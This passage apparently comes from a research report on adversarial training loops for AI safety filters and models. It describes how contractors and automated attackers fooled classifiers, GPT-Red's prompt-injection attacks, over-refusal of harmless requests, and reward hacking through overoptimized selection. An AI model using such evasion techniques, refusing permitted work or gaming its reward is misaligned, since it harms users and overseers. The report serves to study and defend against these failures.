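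Much of that gain disappears if the attacker uses the tool. Someone with the tool needed 26 minutes against the final filter, only slightly longer than someone without it had needed against the baseline. If every further campaign doubled the time, one successful attack would take a full working year after about twelve more campaigns. The experiment gives no evidence that later doublings would be as easy as the first.

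The successful attacks also seemed to become milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten passages per version without knowing which filter each had fooled, and gave somewhat lower ratings to those that fooled later versions. In the worst passage that fooled the baseline, a character had lost a hand. In the worst that fooled the final filter, a woman who had jumped to her death met her father in the afterlife, which only implied that he had died too. This evidence is weak because it rests on one person's judgment of forty passages.

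After retraining, the final filter blocked most of the examples that contractors had written to fool earlier versions. But examples written to fool the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. If retraining had created many new weaknesses, the contractors' examples should have exploited them, and the earlier filters should have caught those examples. Ziegler and colleagues therefore concluded that most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start. That conclusion covers only the kinds of passage these contractors tried, so the comparison would have missed new weaknesses elsewhere.

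### Why the ordinary test could not show a gain

The adversarial rounds made no measurable difference on the 100,033 ordinary sentences.

| Version of the filter | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated residual rate | Harmless sentences blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0.0030% | 25.5% |
| After manual attacks | 3 | 0.0049% | 27.0% |
| After paraphrases | 2 | 0.0034% | 27.8% |
| After tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 0.0022% | 24.5% |

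The fall from 0.0030% to 0.0022% is very weak evidence that the adversarial rounds improved the filter. The baseline filter released about 72,700 of the test sentences, and two of them contained injuries. The exact 95% confidence interval for two failures in a sample of that size runs from about 0.0003% to 0.01%. If the adversarial rounds had halved the true rate, the expected number of misses would have dropped from two to one. Even zero misses would have been inconclusive, because a filter that averages two misses in such a sample will have none about 14% of the time.

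Given the same interval, the test could not have revealed a modest loss either. Looser thresholds provide slightly better evidence, because every version misses more injuries and there are more misses to compare. Ziegler and colleagues raised the threshold as high as 10% and still saw no meaningful difference between the versions, so a large change in either direction seems unlikely.

A more sensitive test would have been expensive. The team estimated that finding one failure at the baseline's residual rate would require labeling about 30,000 random outputs, which would cost about $10,000. Contractors with the editing tool found an adversarial example for about $8. An 80% chance of detecting a halving of the residual rate would require labeling roughly 1.5 million released sentences from each of the two filters, which would cost about half a million dollars per filter at the team's prices.

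The team reduced the number of labels it needed by evaluating all four filters on the same set of unfiltered sentences. This required a correction, because resampling gives the filter more chances to err on prompts that often lead to injuries. For each relevant prompt, the team drew 100 more sentences, measured the share that passed, and weighted the prompt by one divided by that share. For example, if one sentence in 20 passes, the prompt has a weight of 20.

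The correction makes the estimate more accurate on average but more sensitive to individual failures. The weights ranged from 1 to 100 and should add up to roughly the number of test prompts. A single failure on a prompt with a weight of 100 would therefore have added about 0.1 percentage points to the residual rate, more than thirty times the reported figure. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their sample might well have missed a few such failures, in which case the true rate would be substantially higher than their estimate.

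The judges' labels matter just as much at these rates. Across all four versions, the filters missed only four different sentences. The researchers considered just one of them a clear injury, which the final filter caught and the three earlier versions missed. In another, someone tells a man that he "didn't look so good" last time, which might mean that he had been hurt, ill or only drunk. Under a narrower definition of injury, the final filter would have had no clear failures. The two people who labelled each test sentence disagreed 391 times, and a third person settled those cases. If that person had decided just 1% of them wrongly, there would have been about four errors, more than any single filter missed.

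The result also depends on which rate the target refers to. Surge AI described the goal as a very low false negative rate, with a reliability of 99.999%. If the target limits the share of injuries the filter misses, it allows one miss per 100,000 injuries. The baseline filter missed two of 2,447, or about one in 1,200, and the exact confidence interval excludes rates below one in 10,000. If the target instead limits the residual rate of injuries in the released stories, it is 0.001%, which lies within the interval for that rate. Because injuries were already rare before filtering, the released stories could come close to the target even though the filter was far from it.

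Ziegler told Filan that the lack of improvement on ordinary sentences was not very surprising in hindsight. The team had deliberately let contractors write sentences that the generator would almost never produce, because this made examples easier to collect and prepared the filter for unusual situations. But the filter's misses in ordinary stories looked quite different from the contractors' attacks, so the new labels probably did little to remove them.

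### Redwood's reassessment

In September 2022, Redwood Research published a second account of the project and said that its first announcement had been too positive in tone. It had found a much worse failure since finishing the paper. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, used the editing tool to write a romantic garden scene, then "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", then a list of patrol boats and spying techniques. The final filter gave this passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, below its threshold of 0.18%. Finding this failure took about 40 minutes.

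Alexander's article includes other passages from Redwood that follow the same pattern, with a gentle opening, a few words of extreme violence and then an abrupt change to another kind of writing. In one, a man's knees explode before the text turns into sexual spam, and the filter's estimate was 0.04%. Any reader would recognise this failure mode, yet it remained after all three rounds.

Redwood also found that the filter had hardly learned from its adversarial examples. If only scores above 50% had counted as injuries, the final filter would have classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in a held-out set as harmless. Judges had labelled 79% of the rewrites in the training set as injuries. Redwood blamed the small size of the model and the small number of examples, about 6,000. The longer attack times are compatible with this failure. With a threshold of 0.18%, retraining only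 has to raise an example's score from 0.1% to 0.2% to block it, and a score of 0.2% still rates the example as almost certainly safe.

It is unclear how the filter made even this small adjustment. Redwood suspected that it had learned to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks without becoming more robust to other attacks. Passages edited word by word, like the one with the mummified bodies, tend to contain strange vocabulary, and a filter could learn to flag such vocabulary without getting better at recognising injuries. If that explains the doubled attack times, the filter would be little better than the baseline against an attacker with a different style.

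More frequent updates might have exposed this shortcut. Redwood retrained the filter only once while contractors were collecting examples with the final tool, and many contractors reused the same simple tactics. If Redwood had retrained the filter after each small batch, those tactics would have stopped working sooner, and contractors would have had to write passages that looked more like ordinary stories, without the telltale signs. Surge AI similarly expected most of its old strategies to fail against an updated filter. Researchers have since run experiments with many more rounds, but Redwood never tried this on the story task.

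The instructions also led contractors to write mostly borderline examples. Redwood had told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do this is to make the injury barely noticeable. In a typical example, a character says that someone made it "look so damned easy yesterday", referring to a throat-cutting in the prompt, and the reader must infer that yesterday's victim was a different person. People disagreed on about 10% of the adversarial test examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. Redwood thought that rewarding contractors for the most blatant injuries would have been more likely to eliminate the worst failures.

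Ziegler told Filan that the broad definition of injury also made the evaluation harder than necessary. Ziegler would have preferred to count only clear injuries as failures but train the filter to block a wider range of sentences, including ambiguous ones. The difference between the two definitions would have served as a safety margin.

The filter could also fail by misunderstanding a story. If it does not grasp that a crate will crush someone's legs when a timer runs out, it will miss the injury however much the training penalises misses. A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. After reading about the exploding eyes, Quintin Pope, a commenter on Redwood's post, tried the passage on GPT-3. The model missed the violence when Pope asked about it directly but found it when told to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that he would expect a different model to catch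 an example designed to fool the filter. The important question was how long it would take to find a new example that fooled the better model, and neither of them had tested that. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to improve the numbers substantially without solving the basic problem, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

Redwood said it had not shown that adversarial training fails, because its results could be due to poor choices in the training process. It called its own explanations informed speculation. It did take the project as evidence that nobody should expect to achieve robustness easily in a difficult setting "while making lots of mistakes". That is a fair reading of the data. Three rounds of training with about 6,000 adversarial examples did not make a small filter robust, and a strict threshold did far more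 to keep injuries out of ordinary stories than training on the attacks did. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the small model, the borderline examples and the infrequent updates, because the team never varied them one at a time.

Ziegler told a reader that correcting these choices would have meant starting again almost from scratch. The team moved to simpler tasks in which a program can recognise every failure. Ziegler suggested one such task to Alexander, judging whether the parentheses in a string are balanced. A computer can label such examples at almost no cost, which makes it practical to retrain far more often than Redwood could with human judges.

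## What happens over many rounds

Redwood Research stopped after three rounds of attacks, so its results can't show what more rounds would have achieved. Other researchers have run the loop for longer, or have compared it with a control in which people collected examples without trying to fool a model. People wrote the attacks in the early experiments, but programs now usually write them, which makes it practical to update a model hundreds of times.

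### Three rounds against an offensive-language filter

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, tried to make a filter for offensive chat messages harder to fool. Their first filter was a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Paid workers then wrote messages they considered unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger and tried to get them past the filter. After every 1,000 successes, the team retrained the filter on the new messages and started another round. For comparison, the team also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no filter to beat.

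In the first round, 74.3% of the workers' attempts got through. The share fell to 31.1% in the second round and 18.3% in the third. The team also tested each version of the filter on offensive messages kept out of training, 300 ordinary ones and 100 from each round of attacks. The table gives the share each version missed.

| Version of the filter | Ordinary messages | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
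|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After 3,000 ordinary examples | 15% | 42% | 80% | 92% |
| After round 1 | 15% | 30% | 100% | 78% |
| After round 2 | 11% | 19% | 43% | 100% |
| After round 3 | 8% | 14% | 41% | 50% |

The 100% figures were guaranteed, because workers submitted only messages that those versions had missed. The other figures show that training on ordinary messages gave little protection against later attacks. With the same number of training examples, the filter trained on ordinary messages missed 92% of the third-round attacks, while the one trained on the adversarial rounds missed half. The filter trained on the adversarial rounds also missed fewer of the harmful messages in the ordinary test, but partly because it was stricter. It flagged about 3% of the harmless messages in that test, while the other filter flagged 1%.

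The team then had workers continue a conversation, where words that are innocent on their own can be an insult in reply to what came before. 76.8% of attempts got past the filter, slightly more than got past the original filter in round 1. The jump looks smaller in the workers' scores. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries at each, and their average rose from 1.6 in round 3 to 2.89, which corresponds to about 35% of attempts succeeding and is still enough to undo a full round of progress.

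### With and without a model to fool

Dinan and colleagues showed that adversarial examples help against similar attacks. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they help more widely. In the study, 741 people wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some, chosen at random, earned a bonus for each question that a language model answered wrongly, and the rest wrote questions with no model to fool. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

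Kaushik and colleagues then trained several models either on questions that had fooled another model (adversarial training) or on the same number of ordinary questions. After adversarial training, the model RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 49% of new adversarial questions, compared with 43% after ordinary training. On ordinary questions, it scored 68% after adversarial training and 74% after ordinary training. Adversarial training also usually gave worse results on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources. The workers faced the same two models throughout, so the study tested only a single round.

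Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that one round was too few, so they ran 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). The task was textual inference, which means deciding whether a sentence definitely follows from a paragraph. To make 20 rounds feasible, the team used only ten paragraphs and collected many sentences about each. In the last round, one worker fooled the model with the true statement that Michael Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts.

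In each round, three groups wrote 550 sentences each. One group worked without a model. Another tried to fool a model that stayed fixed for the whole study. The last group tried to fool a model that the team retrained after each round on everything the group had written so far. Other workers checked the labels, and about 7,000 sentences per group passed in total. A round took about a day for all three groups.

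The team tested the models on 979 sentences that researchers had written about the same paragraphs without a model in the loop. The model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate after each of the first four rounds, but it soon stopped improving, while the model from the updated loop kept getting better. By round 20, the updated loop's model made 26% fewer errors than the ordinary one. Its error rate was 15.6%, which implies about 21% for the ordinary model. The fixed-model group finished between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant.

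Wallace and colleagues attributed the late advantage to the kind of sentences people wrote. A small set of difficult and varied examples is hard to learn from, but a large one covers more of the task. Only the sentences aimed at the updated model became grammatically more complex from round to round. They also contained fewer clues to the right label. A model given only the sentence, without the paragraph, could guess the label correctly 75% of the time for ordinary sentences and 70% for those aimed at the updated model.

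Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because the gains were flattening. The best model still made more than twice as many errors as people, who got 6.8% of the test sentences wrong. Each adversarial sentence also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because workers took longer to write and check it. The same budget would therefore cover about ten rounds of the updated loop or 20 ordinary ones. The team still judged the updated loop to be better value.

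The benefit did not extend far beyond the ten paragraphs. On two public tests with other texts, the final models from all three groups did about as well as the model they had started from. When the team trained a newer model on the same sentences, those from the updated loop led to 16% fewer errors than the ordinary ones, instead of 26%. Some of the advantage may therefore have been specific to the model the workers had been attacking.

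These error rates are thousands of times higher than the residual rate Redwood measured on ordinary stories. People also often disagree with each other on textual inference tasks. The 20-round study is good evidence that an updated loop can overtake ordinary collection after a slow start, but it didn't test whether the loop can remove the last few failures from a system that is already very reliable.

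### Automated attackers

A program can attack a model many thousands of times for the price of a few human attempts. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used one to run between 5 and 60 rounds of attack and retraining on classifiers of many sizes. The classifiers' tasks included detecting spam and picking the less harmful of two replies. In each round, the program altered 200 examples to make the current classifier fail, and the team retrained the classifier on a mix of altered and normal examples. The attacks became stronger over the rounds because weak ones soon stopped working.

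On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for classifiers of every size. Accuracy on normal examples usually stayed the same or improved. Each test used 500 examples, so even a test with no successful attacks would have shown only that the rate was below about 0.6%.

Howe and colleagues also tested the classifiers on attacks not used in training. The gains carried over to a stronger version of the same attack and to a different, weaker one. When the program inserted its text in a slightly different part of the input, large classifiers kept most of their gains and small ones kept fewer. When it inserted the text at the opposite end, no classifier of any size reliably resisted. Changing the attack's location undid much of the improvement, as in Dinan and colleagues' experiment.

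Language models that write answers need a different arrangement, because something has to judge each answer. Several recent experiments train two roles together, an attacker and a defender. The attacker is rewarded for prompts that draw out harmful answers, the defender is rewarded for answering safely, and another model judges the answers. The defender is what this report calls a generator, so the loop repairs the generator but does not include a filter.

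*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for training the attacker and defender together. It treats training as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender scores below zero for a harmful answer and exactly zero for a plain refusal. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the defender's average score must be at least zero, because it could always refuse. If some prompt still produced a harmful answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the score below zero, which contradicts the equilibrium. So at equilibrium, no prompt produces an answer that the judge considers harmful.

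The theorem doesn't give the number of updates needed to reach equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Even at equilibrium, harmful outputs that the judge fails to detect would remain. The researchers therefore measured the results of training and included a control in which the defender was trained on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a 14-billion-parameter model on four public collections of disguised harmful requests.

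| Test | Before training | After training on fixed attacks | After training against a learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |

Training against the learning attacker gave better results on three of the four tests and made no real difference on DAN. Without an extra stage that kept the models good at conversation, it took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks. Liu and colleagues then tested the trained model against three automated attack programs that adapt their prompts to the target. Two succeeded roughly 40% to 50% less often than before. The third, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded in 66% of cases, down from 76%.

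In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attacker and defender models, switching between them every ten steps until both levelled off after about 500. Attack success against the defender fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, whose prompts looked quite different from the attacker's. This is probably because the attacker had settled on a few kinds of prompt, so the defender learned to resist only those. They cite another method that reached 10.3% on DAN with the same starting model, so this weakness is not inherent in training two models together.

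They also varied parts of the training one at a time, including the frequency of updates, which Redwood suspected had been too low in its own project. Switching roles after every step averaged 6.0% on HarmBench, against 4.9% for every ten steps, a difference well within the variation between runs. Switching more often than every ten steps apparently doesn't help. The attacker's strength seemed to matter more. A defender that trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker failed on 21.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 31.7% for one that trained against an attacker half that size.

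A stronger attacker also makes an unchanged model look less safe. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) reports that over 16 rounds of training, an attacker's success rate against one fixed model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 22% to 68%. Each measurement used the same 1,125 basic requests.

### The loop across generations of a commercial model

OpenAI has used the loop on its production models, with each new model counting as one round. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained with roughly as much computing power as it spends on the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red's main purpose is to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in an email, web page or file for an AI agent to read. Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI has trained each new model partly on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors.

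GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the same set of scenarios. Its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The scenarios left out the other protections around a deployed model, so real attackers would probably succeed less often. GPT-5.6 also resisted all but one of the attacks in a collection that people had written for a public competition in 2025, and the automatic grader had misjudged that one.

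GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks chosen to differ from its training. OpenAI had trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with some sets of tasks and all programming work. Across these tests, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Grading errors account for some of the failures, but even the lowest failure rate, 11%, is nearly three times the headline figure of 4%.

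The decline across models isn't a controlled result, because each GPT model differs from the last in many other ways. A smaller, controlled experiment in the same work trained some defenders against attackers that kept learning and others against fixed attackers. The defenders that faced learning attackers improved fastest and ended up the most robust. During training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to resist one approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. A developer who stopped during a dip would overestimate the defender's robustness.

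Wallace and colleagues also found that an attacker trained against only one defender tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, much as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment. Training it against several defenders at once, each with different weaknesses, kept its attacks more varied. This is a reason to keep training attackers against old versions of a model after replacing them.

### Model size and computing power

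Redwood partly blamed its filter's small size, but size alone is an unreliable defence. Before any adversarial training, Howe and colleagues' attack almost always fooled their smallest classifier of film reviews but fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, the attack fooled one classifier more often than another a fiftieth of its size, and on a simple task of comparing word lengths, size made no difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The larger models took more resources to attack but were not correspondingly harder to break, and the benefit of size depended on the type of attack.

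Model size helps more when combined with repeated rounds of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues found that larger classifiers needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to become as robust as smaller ones. Each round took more computing power, though, and so did the process as a whole. The total was still small compared with the computing power used to build the model. On the spam task, adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computing power as initial training cut an attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%.

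Attackers can also buy more computing power. Howe and colleagues described the relation between an attack's success rate ρ and the computing power κ behind it with a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log₁₀(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = a·log₁₀ κ + b

Here a and b depend on the model and the attack. When ρ is small, the formula is approximately ρ = 10ᵇ·κᵃ, so the success rate grows as a power of the attacker's computing power. If a were 1/2, for example, an attacker with 100 times as much computing power would succeed 10 times as often. Under this model, a defender has a different failure rate for each attacker's computing budget.

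Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against a single input. For every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double its own to keep that success rate. The attacker therefore gains ground if both sides keep doubling. But larger models shifted the whole curve of attack versus defence computing power in the defender's favour, and if that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more computing power than defending it. This prediction extends well beyond the largest model they tested, which had about 12 billion parameters.

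### Extending the curve to one in a million

Experiments like these can show which way of collecting examples lowers the failure rate faster, and whether progress is slowing within the range the tests can measure. That range ends far above one in a million, because the tests described here mostly used between a hundred and a few thousand examples, and showing a rate as low as one in a million takes about three million examples without a failure. To estimate rates that low, a developer has to extrapolate from the measured ones, and very different curves can fit the same few points.

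The three rounds of attacks on the offensive-language filter illustrate the problem. The success rates were 74.3%, 31.1% and 18.3%. These are three of the curves that describe them at least roughly:

| Assumed pattern | Predicted rates in rounds 1 to 3 | When the rate falls below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every round | 74%, 37%, 19% | Round 21 |
| Falls as a power of the round number, 1/k^1.27 | 74%, 31%, 18% | About round 42,000 |
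| Approaches a floor of 12.9%, closing 70% of the gap each round | 74%, 31%, 18% | Never |

Halving fits the second round less well than the power law and the floor do, but those two are practically indistinguishable so far. A long tail of rare failure modes would produce something like the power law, and a blind spot that the workers never found a way to fix would produce the floor. A fourth round would help separate them because the power law predicts 12.8% and the floor predicts 14.5%. Twenty rounds would separate them easily, since the predictions are then 1.7% and 12.9%. But even a perfect match with the power law over 20 rounds would not rule out a floor at 0.1%, which is a thousand times the target.

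More rounds with larger tests would help show which curve fits, but only for attacks of the same kind. In the next test of that filter, the success rate rose again when the workers switched to conversations, which none of the three curves predicts.

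## What each round of repair can break

A falling attack success rate shows that a model has improved on the attacks in the test. But the retraining that lowered the rate can leave other failures in place or cause new ones, because it affects many outputs besides those the developer meant to fix.

### Learning the signs of an attack

Redwood Research suspected that its filter had learned to recognise its contractors' attacks instead of injuries. Any filter can learn this kind of shortcut if its harmful and harmless training examples come from different places. Suppose one contractor, who likes long sentences, writes all the harmful answers about bleach, and the harmless ones come from the service's logs. A filter that blocked long sentences would do well on these examples, and just as well on a test set held back from the same collection.

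Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how misleading such tests can be. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, totalling about 105,000 prompts, and trained classifiers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. (These classifiers check requests instead of answers, but they learn from labelled examples in the same way.) In an ordinary test, with random examples held back from every dataset, one classifier ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin instead held back one whole dataset at a time and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%, which means the share of wrongly ranked pairs was about 22 times as high.

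Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so any clue to a prompt's source also revealed its label. A separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. Removing the 14 clearest shortcuts barely changed the results, because other clues took their place. Fomin does not claim that those shortcuts caused the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close it. One of them, removing the information that best identified the datasets, made performance worse, perhaps because some of that information also helps to recognise attacks.

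Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that several filters treated the wording of a refusal as a sign of harmlessness, whatever else the answer contained. They linked this shortcut to the way developers build training sets. Developers often collect harmless answers to harmful requests from a model that refuses them, and harmful answers from a model that does not. In one widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests had the label "harmless". Two filters whose training data included more varied harmless answers, such as explanations of a danger, were much less susceptible.

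Feng and colleagues also repaired finished filters by switching off the internal components most involved in the shortcut. Across seven filters, the shortcut could hide 16.4% of harmful answers before the repair and 3.4% afterward, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

A developer running the loop can adapt Fomin's test by training without one group of attackers, or one style of attack, and then testing on it. This reveals a shortcut only if the omitted attacks lack the telltale sign. Fomin also warned that a filter that passes such a test can still fail against attackers who adapt to it.

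### Blocking more harmless requests

Shortcuts cause false alarms as well as misses. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes both in AI agents trained to resist malicious instructions. Certain words were common in the attacks and rare in the harmless examples, so the agents learned to react to those words. They missed attacks that lacked the words and refused harmless requests that contained them.

Refusals can also spread without any such shortcut. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model to refuse one prompt makes it more likely to refuse others. The effect is roughly proportional to how similarly the model processes the prompts internally. For example, a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix is close to a request for a way to make poisonous gas. After safety training, two of the models in the experiments resisted more than 90% of attacks, but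 their rejection rates on harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20%.

The loop can make over-refusal worse if each round adds harmful examples but no harmless ones. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports this in a small Portuguese-language model. Between two versions, the number of harmful prompts used to create training examples rose from 50 to 465, and the share of general-purpose data fell from 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, but the test used only 34 harmless prompts, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

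*Safety for Whom?* (2026) measured a much larger trade-off. Training a Qwen model to refuse harmful political requests cut its rate of unsafe answers to a broader set of harmful prompts from 26% to 0.14%. But it also raised the model's refusal rate from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a public test of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals because they ask fewer borderline questions, but the model would be of little use to anyone who often asks about dangerous subjects for good reasons.

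Changing the threshold involves a similar trade-off. When Fomin lowered one classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, it caught more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules), up from 60% to 71%. It also flagged more harmless prompts, up from 3.7% to 6.8%.

Better training data can reduce false refusals, where a model refuses harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes adding harmless examples that share surface features with the harmful ones, so that the model can't rely on those features. Attacks on one test then succeeded 9.7% of the time, down from 84.6% before safety training, and the model made far fewer false refusals than with other training data. When the harmless examples were less similar to the harmful ones, attacks succeeded less often but the model refused more. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that training on the reasons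 for refusing, without the refusal itself, led to fewer false refusals at every amount of safety data tested, from 256 to 2,048 examples.

OpenAI changed what its training rewards. Its earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer in full or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, described an example in which the model o3 answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to judging the answer. One model scores its safety s and another its helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

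r = h·s

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products produce toxic gas. Detailed instructions for making the gas might score h = 1 for helpfulness and s = 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners might score h = 0.7 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.7. The formula therefore discourages unnecessary refusals, but it also lets helpfulness make up for some loss of safety. A fully helpful answer with s = 0.9 would earn 0.9, more than the completely safe warning.

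Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with each method, and had people compare their answers to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. Reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old model's, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. The new model's failures were also milder, since its share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower. Reviewers still rated about one in ten of its answers to these difficult prompts unsafe or borderline unsafe.

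### Selecting the filter's mistakes

If a service resamples until an output passes the filter, the harmful share of released outputs stays the same however many draws it allows. Suppose it instead draws several outputs and releases the one with the highest score. Some outputs score well because they are good and others because the filter overrates them, and with more candidates, the released output is more likely to have an inflated score. Training a generator to raise its score has a similar effect. Researchers call the resulting decline in true quality overoptimization.

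In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large model as the judge and trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, to predict how much the judge would like an answer. They then drew n answers to each prompt and picked the one the reward model scored highest. As n grew, the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising, but the judge's scores rose at first and then fell. A reward model might learn, for example, that longer answers are better, which is true only up to a point.

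The judge's average score, measured from a starting point of zero, closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selected answers differ from the generator's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly overoptimization sets in. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at 100 draws, 92% of the peak gain would remain at 1,000 draws and 56% at 60,000. At about five million, the selected answers would be no better than a single random draw. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 draws, then checked it with 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline.

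Fresh labels can help because they train the reward model on the kinds of answer the generator has started to produce. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found R = d(α − β ln d) and calculated the effect of splitting training into k equal rounds with new labels for each. If α and β stay the same, the final score rises by β·d·ln k. Each doubling of the number of rounds would then raise the score by the same amount.

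Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a small language model. After one round, true quality collapsed if training went on long enough. After four, it no longer collapsed, but the gains had levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, as did restarting the generator from its original version every time. Generators that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover.

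Selection can also weaken a safety check. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a simulated robot arm that considers several movements and chooses one with the help of a checker. They deliberately added errors to the checker, such as noise in the positions of objects. In one test, the system discarded every movement the checker predicted to be unsafe and chose the highest-scoring one left. It chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates to consider, and in 161 when it had 75. Some of the increase may come from decisions where none of the first five candidates looked safe, because these were left out of the count at 5 candidates but could be included at 75.

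Across all 60 tasks, where the system weighed safety against progress, having more candidates was still slightly better overall. With one candidate, the robot broke a safety rule in 10.3% of attempts. With 75 candidates, it broke one in 9.1% of attempts when the checker was faulty and 4.5% when the checker was perfect. The checker's errors therefore cancelled about four-fifths of the potential reduction in violations.

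Using several filters helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining reward models reduced overoptimization, especially if the models had separate initial training. Some overoptimization remained because all the models shared some errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as a developer adds more reward models, their independent errors cancel out but any shared bias remains.

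A developer can also limit how strongly the system favours high scores. Khattar and colleagues chose among candidates at random, giving those with better scores a higher chance of selection. In one condition this cut safety violations from 9.5% to 7.2%, but no single setting worked best everywhere. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a penalty for answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. With this penalty, quality kept improving as the number of draws rose. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that penalising movement away from the original generator had about the same effect as stopping training early. Training against a detector can also make the remaining failures harder to see.

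### Mistaken and malicious labels

Fresh labels help only if most of them are right. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) extended Ferbach and colleagues' analysis of curated training data to cases where some curators are malicious. In each round of their main experiment, an image generator produced 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and simulated user preferences, which ranked aeroplanes highest, determined which 25,000 to keep for retraining.

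With honest preferences, the generator gradually produced more aeroplanes. Wei and Zhang then reversed 20% of the preference labels. When they chose the labels at random, the generator still produced a reasonable share of the favourite classes, although results varied widely between runs. When they chose the labels that would do the most damage, the generator produced mostly the classes that users liked least. The pictures did not look noticeably worse, so a check of image quality would not have detected the change.

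In the theory, the difference depends on the correlation between what the malicious curators reward and what the users want. The average true reward still rises each round if the correlation is positive, but it may fall if the correlation is negative. Random mistakes have no consistent direction, so they mostly slow progress. Honest judges who share a misunderstanding, such as failing to recognise a brand of bleach, could do the same kind of damage as malicious ones.

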